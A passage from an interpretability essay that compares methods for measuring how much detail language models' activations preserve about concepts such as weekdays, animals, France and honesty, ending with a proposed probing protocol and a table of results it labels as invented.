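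In Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model, the flat subspaces scored between 1.54 and 1.59 on average across the six concepts, and the two single directions scored 1.04 and 0.68. Points scattered around the concept's average activation, with no preferred direction, scored 1.39, so most of the subspaces' advantage in that model came from starting at that average. The scattered points did much worse in the other three models, so the subspaces' directions mattered there too. In the larger models, asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher than every method.

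A curve would be expected to do especially well on days. In Gemma-3-27B it scored 1.93, against 1.84 for the best flat subspace, but in Qwen-3.5-4B it was barely ahead, at 1.73 against 1.72. In Llama-3.1-8B it scored 1.71, below all five flat methods, which scored 1.75 to 1.81. Appapogu and colleagues call the curve the best method overall for days, but these results are too mixed to show that it is the right description. Gupta and colleagues argue that the gaps between days mean nothing. If they are right, a curve would also waste many of its sampled points in those gaps.

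Comparing different concepts by their scores would be a mistake, even though the scores share a scale. The coverage score, for example, uses entropy normalised for each concept. If a full score means an even spread over all the possible values, a model gets one for seven days with 2.8 bits of entropy and for thirty animals with 4.9 bits. Half of the coverage score for animals also comes from categories such as birds and reptiles, which days don't have. *MaxBench* is well suited to its purpose, which is comparing methods for one concept.

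Its control set is a list of unrelated everyday things, such as water, a king and a bus. Gemma-3-1B predicted the start of the right word 68% of the time for this list, compared with 40% for plants and 78% for countries. So a model can score well on a collection that people would not normally call a concept.

### Concrete and abstract concepts

In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues asked several language models to rate thousands of words on properties that people had already rated. The models agreed with people most on properties unrelated to the senses, such as emotional tone, less on sensory properties such as smell, and least on properties related to bodily movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on visual properties. These results complicate the expectation that models represent a horse in more detail than honesty because people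 can see and touch a horse.

The models wrote these ratings, so they don't show directly what the activations preserve. Probing may give different results. When Oneata and colleagues probed for everyday attributes of objects, a language model trained on text did about as well as models trained on images. Agreement with people also doesn't measure how detailed a representation is, since a model could make many distinctions that people don't.

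Still, the result shows how much the choice of attributes could affect a comparison. A list heavy in smells, textures and movements would test "horse" where language models are weakest, while a list of emotional associations would suit both "horse" and "honesty". Abstract and concrete words also differ in their geometry. Hu and colleagues found that context moves abstract words in more varied directions, so a cloud of activations for "honesty" could look complex whether or not it preserves more information.

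*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a speculative essay that reports no experiments, suggests that how closely machine concepts match human ones could also depend on the kind of concept. A very capable system might still recognise dogs by the features people use, because there may be no better way. In physics, it might replace our concepts with more useful ones. It might also invent concepts for purposes people don't have, much as the concept of a pawn makes sense only to someone who plays chess. If the essay is right, a list of human distinctions would become a poorer test of some kinds of concept as models improve.

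### Bits and behaviour as a common currency

The earlier example of the seven sizes, days and animals provides the strongest case for comparing concepts of different kinds. Their formats changed every other statistic, but each preserved 2.8 bits. Rotating, rescaling or bending a representation doesn't change the number of bits as long as the values remain distinguishable. Measuring behavioural success doesn't depend on format either, since one can test whether a model answers fine-grained questions about France and about honesty without knowing how it stores those concepts.

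The trouble is that the number of bits depends on which alternatives one considers and how common they are. *SQuIREL* (2026), a method for scoring entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, shows how large this effect can be. Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026), in *SQuIREL*, give each fact in an entry a score of

ρ(p) · −log₂ [N(p, v)/N(p)]

where p is a property such as place of birth, and ρ(p) is how common the property is in a chosen group of entries. The fraction is the share of its recorded values that equal v. Suppose 90% of writers have a recorded birthplace, and for one in 64 of those it is Port-au-Prince. The fact then scores 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 bits. If the group contains only Haitian writers, and half of the recorded birthplaces are Port-au-Prince, the same fact scores 0.9 bits.

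For countries, one could at least agree on a list of alternatives, but the full range of situations involving honesty is much less clear. Someone who favours measuring richness in bits can fix the situations beforehand and limit the conclusion to them. That seems right, but the result then compares two samples of situations, and people will be tempted to read it as a comparison of two concepts.

Behavioural success has a different weakness as a measure, because it depends on the model's ability to use a representation as well as on the representation itself. GPT-2, for example, represents the days of the week in a circle but answers questions about them little better than chance. The ability to use a representation could also differ between concepts of countries and concepts of virtues.

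### Ranking concepts within a kind

If the right alternatives depend on the kind of concept, perhaps only comparisons within a kind make sense. One could say that France ranks near the top of the countries and honesty in the middle of the virtues, without comparing France with honesty.

Nwachukwu and colleagues point out that a Wikidata entry for a planet needs different information from one for a film, so they score entries relative to a group of similar ones. They keep six separate scores, for specific facts, qualifying details, references, links from other entries, links to outside databases, and languages. One can compare two groups on the same score, but not one score with another.

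The separate scores showed differences that a single total would have hidden. Among oil paintings, French entries scored higher on references, links from other entries and qualifying details, while Brazilian entries had higher medians on specific facts, outside links and languages.

Ranking concepts within groups hides differences between the groups. If a model preserved more about every country than about any virtue, the lowest country and the lowest virtue would still have the same rank. A concept's rank also depends on the group chosen, so France could rank differently among countries, members of the European Union and producers of wine.

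Even among concepts of the same kind, a score may not measure the same thing in every group. The score for specific facts correlated with the total number of facts at 0.91 for Brazilian paintings, so there it was largely a count of facts, but the correlation was no more than 0.66 for French paintings. The score for languages was largely a count of languages in every group, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.99.

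### When the label names nothing in the model

Both approaches assume that the model has a representation of honesty to measure, which Räz gives reasons to question. A method that looks for the best match in a fixed list of concepts will always find one, even if the concept the model uses isn't on the list. He also compares networks with languages, which divide the same range of colours into different numbers of categories. A network might likewise divide concepts according to what it has to predict and how much capacity it has. It might separate "doesn't lie" from "doesn't steal" and have nothing that covers both, or have a single category for honesty, sincerity and trust. A score for "honesty" would then describe a mixture of categories in the first case and part of a larger category in the second.

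The evidence on weekdays supports a milder version of this worry, since a shape that looked like continuous time turned out to be closer to seven labels. But it also limits the argument, because Engels and colleagues could change a model's answers by moving an activation from one day's position to another's, so the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" correspond to something those models use. Similarly, in *MaxBench*, subspaces that Appapogu and colleagues fitted to some animals also made the model mention dozens that were absent from their sample, which would be surprising if "animal" were only a label people had imposed.

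An investigator therefore needs to test, for each concept, whether its label corresponds to a unit in the model. Where it does, comparing ranks within a kind is safer for general statements. Comparing bits across kinds can still be worthwhile if the conclusion covers only the distinctions that the investigator tested.

### A protocol for "France" and "honesty"

To test whether a model represents France in more detail than honesty, an investigator would first have to define "more detail" in measurable terms. For example, it might mean that the activation at "France" preserves more of the distinctions people commonly draw between situations involving France than the activation at "honesty" does for situations involving honesty.

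The investigator should next check that each label corresponds to something the model represents. They could find the direction that separates France from Belgium and the one that separates honesty from modesty, then test each direction on passages that describe the concept without naming it. Pushing an activation along the direction should also change the model's answers in the expected way. If "France" passed these tests and "honesty" failed, the comparison should stop there.

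The investigator could get two comparable lists by asking the same thirty people how situations involving each concept differ, then keeping the 16 distinctions they mention most for each concept. For France, these might include region, period and topic. For honesty, they might include whether someone tells the truth to a friend or a court, and whether they lose anything by doing so. For each distinction, the investigator writes 64 passages, half on each side of the distinction, and puts the concept word at the end so that the word's activation can reflect the whole passage.

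Some things can be matched, such as the length of the passages and the number of tokens in each word. Choosing several countries and virtues of similar frequency would deal with part of the frequency problem. Other differences would remain:

- France is a particular place with a name, while honesty is a quality that many people and actions can have.
- Reference works settle most facts about France, but people disagree about what honesty requires.
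- Nobody knows how many distinctions either list leaves out.

The 16 distinctions give 1,024 yes-or-no labels per concept, which would take 1,024 bits to send without a probe. The investigator can use description length to find how many of those bits a probe saves. These results are invented:

| Activation used by the probe | Bits saved, France | Bits saved, honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, at the concept word | 540 | 410 |
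| Trained model, at "it" in place of the concept word | 400 | 250 |
| Untrained model, at the concept word | 150 | 90 |
| Gain from the concept word (first row minus second) | 140 | 160 |

Honesty is slightly ahead of France once the investigator subtracts what the passage alone provides. Before that subtraction, France is ahead by 130 bits. The probe saves 400 bits for France even when the last word is "it", probably because a passage about a strike or a harvest is easy to recognise. The untrained model also shows a gap of 60 bits, which can only come from the wording.

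A random baseline would show whether the remaining gain comes from the concept. The investigator could end the same passages with unrelated words, such as "water" or "bus" from the *MaxBench* control list. If "bus" gained 130 bits on the passages about France, the gain of 140 bits would have little to do with France.

The investigator should also ask the model about each distinction in words, and change one distinction at a time in the activations to see whether only the matching answer changes. Doing all this for ten countries and ten virtues would provide enough scores for Campbell and Fiske's test. It would also show whether a gap between France and honesty is larger than the usual differences among countries and among virtues. The investigator should keep any scores for generality or prominence separate, like the six for Wikidata.

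The investigator should state in advance which results would count against the claim. The claim would fail if the gap disappeared after subtracting the baselines, as it does in the invented results. It would also fail if a list of distinctions from thirty other people reversed the gap, or if probes favoured France while questions and interventions favoured honesty.
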